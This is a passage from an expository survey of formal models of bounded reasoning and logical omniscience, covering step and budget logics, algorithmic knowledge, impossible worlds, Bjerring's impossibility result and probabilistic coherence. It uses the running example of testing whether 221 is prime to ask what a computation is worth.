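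The effort needed for a chain of inferences is the sum of the effort needed for each step. One of Rasmussen's theorems concerns an agent that knows "not not φ" and knows that φ implies ψ. The agent can come to know "φ and ψ" by removing the double negation, applying modus ponens and joining the results. If these steps take 1, 2 and 1 units of effort, reaching the conclusion takes 4. The logic assumes that the agent forgets nothing and that the facts do not change while it thinks. Rasmussen gives axioms for the logic and leaves the matching models to later work.

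Such a theorem describes the computation needed to carry out a derivation, which may be much less than the computation needed to find one. If multiplication counts as a rule, the shortest derivation of "221 is composite" is the single step 13 × 17 = 221, but trial division took six steps to find it. For 8,051, the derivation is again one multiplication, but the search takes 23 divisions. An agent deciding whether to start needs to know how much computation the search will take.

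The logic of Klassen and colleagues measures effort by how deeply an agent must reason by cases. Level 0 contains roughly what the agent can see without considering cases. Suppose the agent learns that it is raining or snowing, that rain closes the road, and that snow closes the road. "The road is closed" first appears in level 1, because deriving it requires splitting into two cases. If it is raining, the road is closed. If it is not raining, it must be snowing, and the road is again closed. Level 2 allows one split inside another, and so on.

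Each level includes all the statements in the level below it and contains only consequences of what the agent has been told. If the agent's information is finite, every consequence appears at some level. For a fixed level and premises in a suitable form, a program can check in polynomial time whether a statement belongs to that level. An agent could therefore call such a program with the effort level as one of the inputs. Klassen and colleagues say that the logic does not determine how much effort to spend, and that an autonomous agent would need some other mechanism to decide this.

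### Paying for evidence

Budget logics often make agents spend resources on information instead of inference. Dolgorukov, Galimullin and Gladyshev (2024), in *Dynamic Epistemic Logic of Resource Bounded Information Mining Agents*, distinguish agents that spend resources on reasoning from perfect reasoners that spend them on answers from a trustworthy source, and model the perfect reasoners. Each question has a cost, each agent has a budget, and a group can pool its resources to ask a question together.

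*Knowledge on a Budget* (Majer, Manoorkar and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account of the resources it takes to obtain evidence. It represents a piece of evidence as the set of states in which that evidence holds. The evidence supports a statement if the statement is true at every state in the set. For each piece of evidence and each state, the models specify which resources are enough to obtain the evidence in that state.

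One of their examples is a device that outputs a stream of 0s and 1s. Suppose the stream begins 0010 and observations are reliable. An agent that watches the first three symbols has evidence that the stream contains a 1, since every stream that begins 001 does. An agent that watches only the first two has no such evidence. If the agent is limited in how many symbols it can watch, the smallest limit that allows this conclusion is 3.

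Majer and colleagues only require resources to form a semiring, a structure with one operation for using two resources together and another for having a choice between them, so resources do not have to be numbers. Watching the stream for 3 symbols and for 5 symbols takes 5 in total, because the observations overlap. For a robot that explores a network, the total is the sum of the distances it travels. In a database, the resources can be the roles that give a user access.

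The formulas of the logic can express the following:

- *F*ₐφ: the agent can obtain evidence for φ with resource *a*.
- □φ: there is truthful evidence for φ, whatever it costs.
- □ₐφ: both of these hold, which means that the agent can obtain truthful evidence for φ with *a*.
- Belief on a budget: with *a*, the agent can obtain evidence for φ that is consistent with all the consistent evidence obtainable with *b*.
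- Knowledge on a budget: the same, with the addition that the evidence is truthful.

The definition of belief has one budget, *a*, for finding support and another, *b*, for finding objections. If both are small, the formula describes people in a hurry who accept an unsubstantiated claim on a social network. If *a* is small and *b* is large, the agent has evidence that takes little effort to find and survives extensive attempts to refute it.

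Majer and colleagues mainly prove that their sets of axioms are complete, meaning that the axioms let one derive from a set of premises whatever follows from it in all the models of a given class. They prove this for their models in general and for two narrower classes. In the first, evidence for a tautology requires no resources, and two further conditions govern the strongest resource and the choice between resources. In the second, the resources required for evidence must also be the same at every state. The budgeted versions of belief and knowledge need an additional operator for "true at every state", and the completeness results for the two narrower classes extend to the language with this operator. Without it, no formula can express that the resources required are the same at every state.

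Majer and colleagues leave open whether their logics are decidable (whether an algorithm can determine if any given formula is valid) and how much computation this would take. Dolgorukov and colleagues prove that their logic is decidable and give an efficient procedure for checking whether a formula holds in a given model.

Neither logic accounts for the resources needed to divide 221 by 13. In *Knowledge on a Budget*, if φ provably implies ψ, any resource that is enough for φ is also enough for ψ, so the agent needs no additional resources to draw consequences. Provable truths imply one another, so they all require the same resources. Majer and colleagues allow that requirement to be above zero, citing hard mathematical proofs as the reason, but then "it is raining or it is not" requires as much as the hardest theorem. In a model whose states all obey arithmetic, "221 is composite" requires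 the same resources as "221 = 221", so a budget of five divisions gives the same result as a budget of six.

The logic is better at representing uncertainty about the resources an agent will need, as long as the agent is observing the world. The time it takes to see the first 1 in a stream depends on the stream, so the resources required can differ between states. But the number of divisions that 221 requires is the same in every state that obeys arithmetic, so those states can't represent uncertainty about it.

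### What an agent can read off before computing

A step logic or a knowledge algorithm with a budget can represent how much computation it takes to test whether 221 is prime, and what the agent would know after each division. An observer who already knows that 13 × 17 = 221 can use such a model to predict when the agent will find the answer. But the agent can't use the model to learn whether the sixth division would give "composite" or "prime" without working out whether 13 divides 221, which is the sixth division itself. Likewise, an agent has to do the level-*k* reasoning to find out whether a statement is in level *k* of Klassen and colleagues' logic. If it could get the result of *k* steps with less computation, it would have no reason to take those steps.

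An agent can, however, know general facts about a procedure without running it. A composite number below 289, the square of 17, has a prime factor no greater than 13, so six divisions are enough to determine whether any number in that range is prime. Rasmussen's notation can express the fact that, after certain steps, the agent will know that the number is composite or know that it is prime. In an everyday example from Klassen and colleagues, an instructor tells a class that the exam will be easy and will need only the first five chapters of the textbook. The students learn something about how hard the answers are to derive without learning any answer, and standard logics of knowledge are not much help in describing this.

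It can also be useful to know that reasoning won't answer a question. In John McCarthy's example, you can be sure you won't find out just by thinking whether the president is standing at this moment. The levels of belief do not identify such cases because they approximate what follows from an agent's information only from below. Klassen and colleagues suggest adding approximations from above.

Facts like these can bound the computation a test needs or rule the test out as pointless, but its value also depends on how likely each verdict is, which the answer "?" doesn't indicate. The table follows trial division for the 119 whole numbers from 170 to 288, where six divisions are enough to settle every case. An agent that knows only that its number is in this range could set its credence that the number is composite to the proportion of composites among the numbers not yet eliminated. The last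 column applies the payoffs of the running example: 10 for a right answer, −10 for a wrong one and 1 for passing.

| Primes tried | Numbers still in play | Proportion composite | Algorithm's answer for 221 | Best act on stopping here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 119 | 0.82 | "?" | answer "composite" |
| 2 | 59 | 0.63 | "?" | answer "composite" |
| 2, 3 | 39 | 0.44 | "?" | answer "prime" |
| 2, 3, 5 | 31 | 0.29 | "?" | answer "prime" |
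| 2, 3, 5, 7 | 27 | 0.19 | "?" | answer "prime" |
| 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 | 24 | 0.08 | "?" | answer "prime" |

The algorithm returns "?" in every row, while the credence falls from 0.82 to 0.08 and the best act changes. Before any division, a full test is worth about 3.7 before costs. After five divisions, the last one is worth about 1.7. If it costs 2, the agent should stop and answer "prime". That answer would lose 10 on 221, but it would be right for 22 of the 24 numbers still possible. An agent that has only the "?" cannot calculate this.

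A designer can avoid the problem by fixing the agent's computation limit in advance. Klassen and colleagues mention Robert Kowalski's proposal for agents that repeatedly take in information, reason for a limited time and act. But to choose among programs by expected utility, an agent would need credences about their results, and it would also need credences to evaluate the deal over *n*. A step logic can describe the agent before and after the test, but the earlier description contains no credence that would make the deal look worth accepting.

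### Adding probabilities to the answers

The obvious reply is to add probabilities, as *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* (Halpern and Pucella, 2005) does for algorithms that make random choices and sometimes give wrong answers. One of its examples is Michael Rabin's test for primes, which picks a random number *a* below *n* and does a quick calculation with *a* and *n*. The result is 0 for every *a* if *n* is prime, and 1 for at least half of the possible values of *a* if *n* is composite. The algorithm returns "Yes, prime" when it gets 0 and "No" when it gets 1, so it never rejects a prime. It accepts a composite number with a probability of at most 1/2, and repeated runs can make that probability as small as one likes.

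Whether such an algorithm returns "Yes" depends on its random choices, so Halpern and Pucella treat these as a sequence of coin tosses and put a probability distribution over the sequences. This determines how likely a "Yes" is if *n* is prime and if *n* is composite, but not how likely *n* is to be prime after a "Yes". By Bayes' rule, that probability also depends on the agent's credence before the test, which Halpern and Pucella do not want to assume.

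Halpern and Pucella measure the weight of evidence instead. An answer's weight for a hypothesis is its probability under that hypothesis divided by the sum of its probabilities under all the hypotheses. In the worst case, where exactly half of the values of *a* expose a composite number, a "Yes" has probability 1 if *n* is prime and 1/2 if it is composite. Its weight is therefore 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, for "prime" and 1/3 for "composite". They warn against reading these weights as probabilities, even though the weights add up to 1.

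The running example shows why the warning matters. Take the same worst case and a single run of Rabin's test:

| Credence in "composite" before the test | After a "Yes" | After a "No" | Worth of one run before cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 1 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.90 | 1 | 0 |

At 0.5, the agent would pass and get 1 if it had no test. With the test, it has a 75% chance of a "Yes", after which answering "prime" has an expected payoff of 3.33, and a 25% chance of a "No", after which it is sure of 10. The average is 5, which is 4 more than passing. At 0.95, the agent answers "composite" whatever the result, so it gains nothing from a single run. The weight of a "Yes" is 2/3 in both rows. The agent needs the figure in the first column to decide whether to run the test, and the algorithm does not provide it.

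A second gap is that the framework does not represent uncertainty about the results of deterministic tests. Its probabilities come from an algorithm's random choices, and trial division makes none, so the sixth division of 221 finds a factor with probability 1. An agent that has done five divisions and wants to forecast the sixth is uncertain about arithmetic, which these probabilities do not capture. The framework also requires every knowledge algorithm to halt but does not record how long it takes, so running time has to be modeled separately.

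Even the weights for Rabin's test depend on the agent not knowing *n*, the number being tested. Halpern and Pucella first calculate them for an agent, Alice, whose possible states include every number, prime or composite. Once she knows *n*, only one state is left, so the definition gives the full weight of 1 to the truth about whether *n* is prime, whatever the algorithm returns.

Halpern and Pucella restore the expected weights by letting Alice consider worlds that break the laws of arithmetic. In one world *n* is prime. In the others *n* is composite and more than half of the values of *a* would reveal this, though the exact fraction differs between worlds. A "Yes" again gives "prime" a weight of at least 2/3. But this repair depends on impossible worlds, and Alice still needs a credence that *n* is prime before she can tell whether the test is worth running.

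## Impossible worlds: giving weight to outcomes that logic rules out

To describe what Alice expects from Rabin's test on a number she knows, Halpern and Pucella had to let her consider worlds where arithmetic fails. Allowing such worlds also gives the agent in the running example something it has lacked so far, a world where *n* is prime alongside a world where *n* is composite. It requires rejecting the last of Hintikka's four conflicting claims, that every world that is possible for all an agent knows is also logically possible. Hintikka himself rejected this claim in 1975, writing that some worlds "look possible and hence must be admissible as epistemic alternatives", although logic rules them out.

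### Truth by stipulation

At a possible world, the truth of a complex statement depends on the truth of its parts. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when both A and B are true. Impossible worlds have no such rule. In the approach that Halpern and Pucella credit to a 1982 paper by Veikko Rantala, the modeller attaches a list *C*(*w*) of statements to each impossible world *w*, and the statements true at *w* are exactly those on the list. The list can contain "A and B" without A, contain both A and "not A", or be empty.

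The definition of knowledge stays the same, except that *W*′, the set of worlds the agent considers possible, may now include impossible ones. An agent can therefore know φ and know that φ implies ψ without knowing ψ, if some world in *W*′ lists the first two statements and omits ψ. Logic does not change, because a statement still counts as valid if it is true at all the possible worlds.

The running example needs only two worlds, one where *n* is prime and one where *n* is composite. One is impossible, and the agent can't tell which. Halpern and Pucella consider this the natural model of someone who wonders whether a number is prime. They also put "Alice does not know that *n* is prime" on the impossible world's list, so that she knows the limits of her knowledge.

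### Where the approaches come apart

As long as a model deals only with knowledge and leaves out probability, it makes no difference to what one can express whether one uses awareness sets, knowledge algorithms or impossible worlds. Take any finite list *F* of statements, however incoherent, and any consistent set of facts. Each approach has a model where those facts hold and the agent knows exactly the statements in *F*. Halpern and Pucella review the proof, which builds the models as follows:

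- A syntactic structure, which just lists what the agent knows, uses *F* as the list.
- A knowledge algorithm returns "Yes" to the statements in *F* and to no others.
- An impossible-worlds model puts a single world in *W*′, an impossible one whose list is *F*.
- An awareness structure uses *F* as the awareness set and leaves *W*′ empty.

The last construction works only because the agent considers no world possible. Every statement is then trivially true at all the worlds it considers possible, so the awareness set alone determines what it knows. But a probability distribution requires at least one world. Once *W*′ has a member, an awareness structure contains a coherent world where everything the agent knows must be true, so it can no longer represent an incoherent *F*. The impossible-worlds model works unchanged because its *W*′ already contained a world. In syntactic structures and knowledge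 algorithms, what the agent knows doesn't depend on *W*′, so weights on the worlds don't affect it.

### Credences with almost no laws

The probability of a statement is still the total weight of the worlds where it is true, and the weights still add up to 1. In awareness structures, this preserved every law of probability (Theorem 4.1). Halpern and Pucella's Theorem 4.2 shows that when worlds may be impossible, the only constraint left on a statement's probability is that it lies between 0 and 1. Two equivalent statements can have different probabilities, because a world with some weight may list one and omit the other. The probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to more than 1 if the worlds that list both have more total weight than the worlds that list neither, and to less than 1 if they have less.

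The proof includes a recipe for producing any credences one likes. Suppose an agent is to have a credence of 0.1 in "1 + 1 = 2", 0.6 in "*n* is prime" and 0.6 in "*n* is not prime". Put the numbers in increasing order and use the gaps between them as weights:

| Weight of the world | Statements true there |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | all three |
| 0.5 | "*n* is prime" and "*n* is not prime" |
| 0.4 | none of them |

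The recipe works for any finite list of statements, so impossible worlds allow the credence of 0.5 that the agent needs, but they also allow every other assignment. Dogramaci reaches a similar conclusion by philosophical argument in *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience*. He considers the proposal that credences should obey the laws of probability over the ways a person thinks the world might be, rather than over the logically possible worlds. On the interpretation he examines, the proposal places no requirements on anyone.

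The agent in the table would pay 0.6 for each of two bets, one that returns 1 if *n* is prime and one that returns 1 if *n* is not prime. It considers both prices fair because it gives a weight of 0.6 to worlds where both bets pay. But exactly one bet pays, whatever *n* is, so the agent spends 1.2, gets back 1 and loses 0.2.

The seller of these bets doesn't need to know anything about *n*. An agent with a credence of 0.5 in each statement can also lose money, but only to someone who has done a computation that it hasn't. Hacking's weakened standard of coherence depends on this difference. An agent can avoid losing to a seller who knows nothing about *n* by admitting only worlds where exactly one of "*n* is prime" and "*n* is not prime" is true.

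Elliott (2019), in *Impossible worlds and partial belief*, points out another difficulty. In the standard theory a proposition is a set of worlds, and probability applies to such sets. Under weak assumptions, most sets of possible and impossible worlds cannot be expressed. With three statements and a world for every way of marking them true or false, there are 8 worlds and 256 sets of worlds, but the statements pick out only three of those sets. Adding "A and B" to the language doesn't help much, because its truth at an impossible world has to be stipulated separately. This makes it hard to say what most of the credences are about, or to check them, though it may not be a problem for a program that just adds up weights.

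### The link between a test and its subject

An agent can misjudge the value of a computation even if each of its worlds gives every statement exactly one truth value. To value the test in the running example, the agent needs worlds that specify both whether *n* is composite and what the test returns, which makes four combinations. The table shows three ways of weighting them, all of which give a 0.5 probability that *n* is composite.

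| | Test always right | Weight 0.2 on wrong answers | Answer independent of *n* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Composite, test returns "composite" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Prime, test returns "prime" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.25 |
| Composite, test returns "prime" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Prime, test returns "composite" | 0 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Expected utility with the test | 10 | 6 | 1 |
| Worth of the test before cost | 9 | 5 | 0 |

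In the middle column, a result of "composite" leaves two worlds, with weights of 0.4 and 0.1. The agent's credence that *n* is composite rises to 0.8, so answering "composite" has an expected utility of 6. Answering "prime" after a result of "prime" also has an expected utility of 6. Passing without the test gives 1, so the test is worth 5. In the last column, the result leaves the credence at 0.5, so the agent passes, as it would have without the test, and the test is worth nothing. In general, if wrong answers from the test have a total weight of *e*, the test is worth 9 − 20*e*, which reaches 0 when *e* is 0.45.

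No set of bets shows that the last two columns are incoherent if "*n* is composite" and "the test returns 'composite'" are treated as unrelated statements. But the columns violate the mathematical fact that this test returns "composite" exactly when *n* is composite. An agent that knows this fact should give no weight to worlds that break it, but the semantics allows the agent to give them weight.

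The middle column can still be reasonable. Whether a program does what its author intended is a logical fact, and an agent that hasn't checked the program for bugs may have good reason to give 0.2 to wrong answers. So the worlds an agent should include depend on which general facts about its tests it has already established.

### Describing worlds without inspecting them

Halpern and Pucella acknowledge that it is often unclear which impossible worlds to use. Philosophers have discussed what such worlds are much more than how to generate them. Hintikka proposed Rantala's "urn models" as candidates, in which the stock of objects can change as one draws from it, but these do not provide a way to generate worlds even for the question of whether *n* is prime.

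It is also unclear how anyone could imagine such a world. Suppose *n* is prime and the agent imagines a world where it is composite. That world should contain two smaller numbers whose product is *n*, but an agent that understands multiplication and looks closely will find none. Halpern and Pucella answer that people describe a set of worlds by a condition, without listing the worlds or checking each one, so some of the worlds that fit the description may be impossible.

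A contradiction can get in this way without anyone noticing. In one of their examples, the rules allow female students to play sports but forbid female faculty members from doing so. If a woman is both a student and on the faculty, someone who builds worlds by applying every rule whose conditions are met will produce a world where she both may and may not play sports.

They formalise the idea with an implicit structure, which has three parts: a set *S* of worlds, a list of true statements for each world, and a filter *T* that returns "true" or "false" for each world. The agent considers a world possible if and only if *T* returns "true" for it. The filter should be a simple test that removes only clearly impossible worlds. For example, it might establish that 3 is prime, but not that 2^24036583 − 1 is. With more resources, the filter can remove more impossible worlds.

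Suppose the agent cares whether each of *k* numbers is prime. The description has a world for every combination of answers, 2^*k* in all, and doesn't specify how multiplication works in them. The agent knows that all but one of these worlds are impossible, but at first the filter excludes none of them. If the agent then works out that the first number is prime and the second composite, the filter keeps only the worlds consistent with both results, a quarter of the total.

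The construction can also represent a partly completed computation. Suppose an agent knows its number is 221 but has not yet divided it by anything. Each world specifies a smallest prime factor for 221, and the world's weight is the share of the 119 numbers from 170 to 288 that have that smallest prime factor.

| Smallest prime factor of 221 in this world | Weight | Divisions needed |
|---|---|---|
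| 2 | 60/119 | 1 |
| 3 | 20/119 | 2 |
| 5 | 8/119 | 3 |
| 7 | 4/119 | 4 |
| 11 | 3/119 | 5 |
| 13 | 2/119 | 6 |
| none (221 is prime) | 22/119 | 6 |

Only the world with 13 is possible. Each failed division removes the top remaining row, and rescaling the other weights gives the same falling credences, from 0.82 to 0.08, that counting the surviving numbers gave for trial division. But the agent can now also calculate, before dividing, that there is an 80/119 chance that 2 or 3 is a factor. Trying both before it answers raises its expected utility from 6.30 to 7.14, a gain of 0.84 before subtracting the utility lost by doing the divisions. The agent also expects a full test to take about 2.5 divisions. A model made only of possible worlds would have to give the true number, 6.

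This goes a long way towards meeting the first three of the five requirements. However, the implicit structure has no weights, so they came from classifying 119 numbers, which takes far more work than testing 221. An agent facing a much larger number would have to rely on general results about how common primes and small factors are. Thirty separate questions about primes would also produce more than a billion worlds, too many for a practical agent to store or filter one at a time.

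Impossible worlds also let the agent give weight to both outcomes of the deal over *n* before the test, which standard models don't allow. But once the test has ruled out the world where *n* is composite, the agent has no reason within the model to pay.

### Deriving the worlds from preferences

One can try to infer the worlds from an agent's behaviour instead of having the modeller choose them. Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, starts with a choice between $100 and a box. The box contains nothing if the 10,000th digit of the square root of 2 is 1, and $200 otherwise. If the digit is not 1, then in the standard theory the box pays $200 in every state of the world, so a rational person must take it. But someone who doesn't know the digit might well prefer the $100.

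The obvious remedy is to add states where the digit is 1 and leave the rest of the theory alone. Lipman finds three problems with it, which may explain why Savage doubted that one could extend the theory:

- Savage's theory requires preferences over every act, where an act is any assignment of outcomes to states. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and each could be anything from 0 to 9, there are at least 100,000 states. A theory of limited reasoners would then ask them to compare vastly more acts than the standard theory does.
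- Some of the added states are very strange. If the box contains 200 × 1 dollars and the agent fails to see that this is $200, there has to be a state where 200 times 1 is not 200. The theory needs some reason to include that state.
- Savage also requires sensible preferences after the agent learns any event. With impossible states, one such event is that envelope *a* contains $10 more than *b*, *b* contains $10 more than *c*, and *c* contains $10 more than *a*. It is hard to see what a sensible preference among the envelopes would be.

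Lipman therefore starts with only the logically possible states and the usual acts. He treats pieces of information as separate items, even if they are logically equivalent, and looks at the agent's preferences after it receives each consistent set of these items. From these preferences he derives the impossible worlds, utilities and probabilities together, as parts of a formula that reproduces the agent's choices. An agent that prefers the $100 must have a world in its representation where the box is empty. If it cares only about the expected amount of money, that world has a weight of at least 0.5. This method adds no new acts, the agent's behaviour justifies each added world, and nobody has to rank the three envelopes after learning something contradictory.

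Lipman also responds to the worry that deciding how to think is harder than the original problem. Lipman replies that it makes no sense to ask how an agent carries out a complex task if the task is only the theorist's way of representing what the agent does. This is a good answer for an economist describing someone else, but an agent deciding whether to test *n* can't infer its credences from its preferences, because it needs the credences to work out what to prefer. An observer who sees the agent pass can infer a credence between 0.45 and 0.55, but only after the agent has chosen.

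### Bjerring's impossibility result

Neither filters nor preferences settle whether a principled class of worlds exists between the perfectly logical and the completely lawless. The philosopher David Lewis thought he could reason about subtly impossible situations, but admitted in a letter that he didn't understand what distinguished them from blatantly impossible ones. In *Impossible Worlds and Logical Omniscience* (2013), Jens Christian Bjerring made the distinction precise for propositional logic and proved that, under a standard assumption about worlds, no such intermediate worlds exist.

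Bjerring wants to model an agent that is logically competent without being omniscient. Such an agent may fail to notice that a complicated statement is contradictory, but it never takes "it is raining and it is not raining" to be possible. He treats a world as a set of sentences and calls it blatantly impossible if at most one application of an inference rule leads from sentences in the set to some A and "not A". His theorem is that no collection of worlds satisfies all three of these conditions:

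- Some of the worlds are impossible.
- Every world is complete: for each sentence A in the language, it contains A or "not A".
- None of the worlds is blatantly impossible.

To see why, take any world *w* that is complete and not blatantly impossible.

1. For each sentence A, *w* contains A or "not A", because it is complete. It cannot contain both, because that would be an open contradiction. It therefore contains exactly one of them.
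2. Suppose *w* contains A and "A implies B". If it did not contain B, it would contain "not B". But one use of modus ponens gives B, and *w* would be blatantly impossible. So it contains B.
3. Suppose instead that *w* lacks A or contains B. If it did not contain "A implies B", it would contain the negation of that sentence. One step from the negation gives both A and "not B", and at least one of these contradicts a sentence in *w*. So it contains "A implies B".
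4. "Not" and "implies" therefore behave at *w* just as they do in a truth table. Call each basic sentence true if *w* contains it. Working up from shorter sentences to longer ones, one finds that every sentence in *w* is true on this assignment. Hence *w* is consistent, and it is a possible world after all.

The argument also covers the other connectives, since "not" and "implies" can define them. Every complete impossible world is therefore blatantly impossible. Excluding these worlds leaves only possible worlds and makes the agent omniscient, while admitting them means the agent may miss even the simplest inference.

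The two-world model of *n* seems to be a counterexample only because propositional logic treats "*n* is prime" as a basic sentence with no internal structure, so neither world contains an obvious contradiction. Once the language includes the steps of a calculation, a complete world with the wrong answer must contain a mistake somewhere, however finely the steps are divided. Suppose the language contains "83 × 97 = 8,051" and "if 83 × 97 = 8,051, then 8,051 is not prime". In a complete world where 8,051 is prime, one of these must be false or modus ponens must fail. If the multiplication is false, one can add the lines 83 × 90 = 7,470, 83 × 7 = 581 and 7,470 + 581 = 8,051. Then one of those must be false too, or the world must fail to combine them.

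This is less damaging than it looks for an agent that is planning its computations. Bjerring notes that the language of the worlds may be small, and implicit structures keep it small by leaving out the details of multiplication. His definition also counts only the steps of the refutation, not the work of finding it. A complete world contains infinitely many sentences, and the two or three that contradict one another may be as hard to find as the factors of a large number. The agent may therefore be unable to exclude a world yet, even if it is blatantly impossible in Bjerring's sense.

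Bjerring thinks the most promising response is to allow incomplete worlds, which leave some sentences undecided. But once the worlds carry probability, they can lead an agent to accept bets that guarantee a loss. Suppose the agent puts a weight of 0.2 on worlds that contain neither "*n* is prime" nor "*n* is not prime", and splits the rest equally between worlds that contain the first sentence and worlds that contain the second. Its credence in each sentence is then 0.4, so it would sell both of the earlier bets for 0.4 apiece. It would collect 0.8 and pay out 1, so it is again sure to lose 0.2.

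Incomplete worlds don't automatically produce a competent agent either. Bjerring and Skipper showed in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* (2019) that if a world contains every easy consequence of its own sentences, it contains all their consequences, because easy steps can be chained together. Sets of beliefs closed under easy inferences have the same problem. Requiring the worlds to obey a weaker, non-classical logic still leaves the agent omniscient in that logic. It also misdescribes a program that searches for proofs in classical logic and runs out of time.

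In *Logical information and epistemic space*, Jago (2009) proposes keeping the worlds that are not obviously impossible and accepts that "obviously" has fuzzy boundaries. In later work, he holds that it is never determinate that an agent misses a particular easy consequence of what it knows. Bjerring and Skipper reply with an agent that believes *p*₁, "*p*₁ implies *p*₂", "*p*₂ implies *p*₃" and so on, and can apply modus ponens only once. Since the agent is not omniscient, it must miss some easy consequence, and the only one it could miss is *p*₂, so it determinately misses *p*₂.

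### Letting the agent reason

Bjerring and Skipper's own solution is to define competence by an agent's ability to move from one state of belief to another by reasoning, rather than by what its worlds are like. Their worlds can contain any incomplete or inconsistent set of sentences. If someone asks a competent agent about an easy consequence of its beliefs, it can work out the answer on the spot, even though it did not believe the answer before.

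The formula ⟨*n*⟩*B*φ means "after some *n* steps of reasoning, the agent believes φ". An *n*-expansion of an impossible world keeps all its sentences and may add others that follow from them within *n* steps. A possible world already contains everything that follows from its sentences, so its only expansion is itself. To reason for *n* steps, the agent replaces each world it considers possible with one of that world's *n*-expansions. The formula is true if the agent can choose these expansions so that φ is true at all of them.

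By their main theorem, the steps needed for the premises and the inference add up. If an agent can come to believe *p* after 1 step and "*p* implies *q*" after 2, and modus ponens takes 1 step, it can come to believe *q* after 4. Their framework resembles Rasmussen's logic, which also tracks how much reasoning each inference takes, but theirs includes a class of models.

As a reply to the 2013 theorem, this account abandons two of the three conditions, since it admits both incomplete worlds and blatantly impossible ones. It still coherently describes an agent that is competent without being omniscient, which was the purpose of those conditions. But ⟨*n*⟩*B*φ requires only that a suitable chain of steps exists, so, like Rasmussen's logic, it leaves out the work of finding the chain. An agent asked whether 8,051 is composite will not answer immediately, even if multiplying 83 by 97 counts as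 a single step. The account works best for inferences where the premises make the next step obvious.

Adding weights to these models raises another problem. Suppose an agent gives 0.5 to a world that contains "221 is prime" and 0.5 to one that contains "221 is composite", then works out that 13 × 17 = 221. Expansion adds "221 is composite" to the first world but does not remove "221 is prime". If each expanded world keeps its original weight, the credence in "composite" rises to 1 while the credence in "prime" stays at 0.5. To reduce the credence in "prime" to 0, the agent has to discard worlds that have become contradictory, as the filter of an implicit structure does. Bjerring and Skipper deliberately leave open how an agent should respond to finding a contradiction in its beliefs.

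Other dynamic models also track the effort of reasoning. *The effort of reasoning* (Smets and Solaki) arranges the impossible worlds according to the effects of inference rules and models how much each step demands of the agent. *The Logic of Fast and Slow Thinking* (Solaki, Berto and Smets, 2019) combines such rules with psychologists' distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Fast thinking changes which worlds seem plausible without using the agent's cognitive resources, while slow thinking applies a chosen rule, such as modus ponens, and uses up some of them. In *Logical Models for Bounded Reasoners* (Solaki, 2021), the agent draws only the conclusions its resources allow.

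These models come closer to meeting the third requirement, because they represent how much of the agent's resources each step uses, but they lack the numbers that the first requirement calls for. Solaki and colleagues rank worlds from more to less plausible. An agent that finds "composite" more plausible than "prime" has the same ranking whether its credence in "composite" is 0.6 or 0.95, even though the test is worth 8 in the first case and 1 in the second. They say the framework could include degrees of belief but leave this to further work, as does Solaki's dissertation.

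Such an extension would also have to handle forecasts. In Bjerring and Skipper's models, the lists at impossible worlds can include sentences about the agent's own future beliefs, such as "after six steps, the agent believes that 221 is composite". If the worlds had weights, the agent could have a credence in that sentence before taking the steps. But the sentence's truth value at an impossible world is stipulated independently of whether 221 is composite there. An agent could have credence 0.08 that 221 is composite and 0.9 that it will find a factor, and the dynamic rules would not correct it.

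## Probabilities for statements not yet proved or refuted

An agent might have a credence of 0.08 that 221 is composite and 0.9 that it will find a nontrivial factor of 221. The standard laws of probability rule out this combination, because finding such a factor would prove that 221 is composite. But they also rule out a credence of 0.5 in any mathematical truth, even one the agent has not yet proved. The betting argument for these laws is that an agent who violates them would accept a set of bets that is certain to lose money. Most attempts to find weaker laws that allow uncertainty about mathematics but still rule out the first kind of error have kept this argument and changed which losses count against the agent.

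### Coherence relative to what the agent knows

Under the betting argument, credences are irrational if they expose an agent to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each look fair to the agent but together lose money in every possible case. In Bruno de Finetti's version, the cases are the logically possible ones. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, point out that an agent then counts as irrational even if it would lose only to someone who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't.

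Ian Hacking's remedy, in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967), was to count a case as possible unless the agent knows that it does not hold. The laws of probability then bind the agent only where it knows the relevant logical relation. It must give a credence of 1 to any statement it knows is a theorem, and if it knows that two statements are incompatible, its credence in "one or the other" must be the sum of its credences in each. Hacking did not assume that an agent knows everything implied by what it knows.

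Under Hacking's standard, an agent that knows that *n* is either prime or composite, and not both, may not give each a credence of 0.6. Once it knows that 83 × 97 = 8,051 and has concluded that 8,051 is composite, it must give that statement a credence of 1. Before then it may choose 0.5, 0.95 or 0.001. Finding that 8,051 isn't divisible by 2, 3 or 5 should lower its credence in "composite", but the standard doesn't require this. How the agent's credence changes after these divisions depends on the conditional credences it started with, which it was also free to choose.

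Meeting the standard at least takes little computation, because the agent never has to discover a new logical relation. The philosopher Daniel Garber objected that proposals of this kind preserve too little of the mathematics of probability and build the contested notion of knowledge into a theory that had not needed it.

### Unproved implications as basic statements

Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, keeps all the laws of probability but changes the language they apply to. He begins with a puzzle from the philosopher of science Clark Glymour. In 1915 Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known about for more than half a century. They already gave the anomaly a credence of 1, and updating on a statement with a credence of 1 changes nothing. So under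 standard Bayesian theory, the anomaly could not have raised anyone's confidence in Einstein's theory.

Garber answers that Einstein became more confident in the theory when he discovered that it entailed the anomaly. A logically omniscient physicist would have known about the entailment as soon as he formulated the theory. Theories of evidence must therefore account for how agents learn logical facts, even if the theories are meant only for empirical science.

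On one such account, an agent that learns that a hypothesis *h* entails *e* sets its credence in *e* given *h* to 1 and then restores coherence in some way. Garber rejects this account because the agent could restore coherence by raising its credence in *h*, lowering it or leaving it unchanged. The account also fails in Einstein's case, because if *e* already has a credence of 1, so does *e* given *h*, and the agent has nothing to adjust. Garber prefers that the agent update on "*h* entails *e*" by the ordinary rule, as it would on an observation. The agent can do this only if its credence in that statement was strictly between 0 and 1 beforehand.

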